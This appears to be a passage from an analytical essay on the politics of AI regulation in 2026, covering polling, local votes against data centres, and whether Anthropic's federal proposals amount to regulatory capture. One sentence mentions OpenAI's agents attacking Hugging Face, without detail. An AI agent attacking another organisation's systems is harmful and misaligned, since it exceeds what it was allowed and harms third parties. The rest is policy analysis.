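If Olson is right, most people will favour AI safety rules but few will do much to support them. Polls from 2025 fit that description. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% preferred faster development. Pew Research Center found that 58% were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little, while 21% were more worried that it would go too far. But when Gallup asked people that year to name the country's most important problem, about 1% or fewer mentioned technology of any kind.

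These answers suggest why a politician can ignore a large majority. Suppose 1% of voters choose a candidate based on their position on AI regulation, and four-fifths of those voters want more of it. A candidate who opposes regulation loses at most a net 0.6% of the vote, which matters only in a very close race. If 10% of voters chose that way, the loss could reach 6%, enough to decide many elections.

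AI may have become more important to voters since those polls, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and hundreds of AI company employees called for a way to slow down. But Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main issue in the 2026 campaign.

### Why towns organised against data centres

Voters were much less passive about data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. Political Wire reported in November 2026 that, by CNBC's count, local ballots in 10 states included 41 measures on data centres and the industry lost nearly all of them. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

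A local fight is much easier to organise than a national one. Suppose a data centre would add $200 a year to the bills of 5,000 households for ten years, and a $20,000 campaign would raise the chance of stopping it by 20 percentage points. The campaign is worth $400 to each household, so fifty of them could pay for it and break even. They probably know each other, and they can see who is helping. A ballot measure also covers one issue, whereas a candidate for Congress has positions on dozens. The company can often build somewhere else, so it has less reason to fight hard over any one town.

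That explanation fits the contrast with safety law, but the votes do not prove it. Some people may have voted against data centres because they fear or dislike AI in general and had no other chance to vote on it. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Sledge that companies had underestimated public anger about both the construction and AI itself. If local costs are the main cause, opposition should be strongest near the proposed site and fall when a developer covers the extra electricity costs. General hostility to AI would depend much less on how close people live to the site or who pays for the electricity.

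The local issue of data centres has already become part of national politics. In South Carolina, the winning Senate candidate called her opponent "Data Center Darline", and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger about data centres helped Democrats across the country. However, promising lower electricity bills to win votes doesn't commit a politician to regulating dangerous models, and turning away a data centre in one town doesn't make AI safer if the company builds it in the next county.

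### Do the leading developers want to shut out rivals?

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies want rules that protect them from competition. Writers on the right and the left share this suspicion. On the right, Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic needs to keep its place in an effective oligopoly. On the left, Noah (2026) supports regulation in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

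Regulatory capture could work through fixed costs. If testing, audits and security cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of its revenue, while one with $100 million pays half. This matters more if the rules cover small companies that build cheaper models than if they cover only frontier developers, because a newcomer that can spend billions on training can also afford the audits.

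Amodei set out five principles for a federal law:

1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside testers examine frontier models, and the government can block a model's training, internal use or release.
3. Embedded evaluators get roughly the same access as employees.
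4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement. It could be a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

He argues that voluntary restraint is too fragile because "all it takes is the defection of one company". He also wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they followed the law. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agrees with both points. A company that only wanted protection would have little reason to ask for either.

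Anthropic's lobbyists had asked for something rather different six weeks earlier. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) points out that the draft let auditors certify themselves and set no standards for them. The Commerce Department could have stopped a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court, which would have had to consider the harm to the developer. The draft would also have overridden the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Hashim did find it better than the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its rules on company security.

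The draft fits the charge that companies use regulation to avoid stricter rules better than the charge that they use it to keep out newcomers. Its weak audits would have kept out few newcomers, but it would have shielded every developer, including Anthropic's rivals, from tougher state rules. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic promised changes after safety advocates objected. Amodei said in December that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone further than intended and that he had not read it (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026). That may well be true, but lawmakers often work from the text lobbyists give them, and few will compare it with an essay.

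A company's motives are hard to observe, and it can have several at once. DuPont's support for the ozone treaty was good for both the ozone layer and DuPont. What a developer asks for still provides some evidence:

| | If it wants to shut out rivals or avoid stronger rules | If it wants to be bound along with its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller developers | Asks for the same fixed costs for everyone | Accepts lighter rules for companies far from the frontier |
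| Enforcement | Prefers weak or friendly auditors | Accepts independent ones who can stop its own models |
| State laws and lawsuits | Wants a federal law to replace them | Lets them stand |
| Someone else's stricter bill | Lobbies against it | Supports it even if it hurts profits |

Amodei's principles belong mostly in the right-hand column and the October draft mostly in the left. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also quotes Amodei's argument that Anthropic's six-week training delay is substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The last row of the table will be the hardest to fake, because lobbying records will show what each company did when Congress considered a bill that would cost it money.

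Share prices offer another test, similar to the one Meng and Rode used for the climate bill. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so researchers can now see how its share price changes when a strict bill becomes more likely to pass. If its shares rose while those of smaller rivals fell, investors would apparently expect the law to protect Anthropic. If its shares fell too, investors would apparently expect the law Anthropic is asking for to cost it money.

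The market's reaction to the midterms is a first hint that investors did not expect a Democratic Congress to regulate AI in ways that protected the largest companies. Smith describes a $2.5 trillion sell-off of technology shares in the days after the vote, with historic losses for a group of giants including Nvidia, Alphabet and Meta. If investors had expected such protection, those shares should have held up better. But the election also changed what investors expected on taxes, competition policy and data centres, and Nvidia sells chips to newcomers as well as to the leaders.
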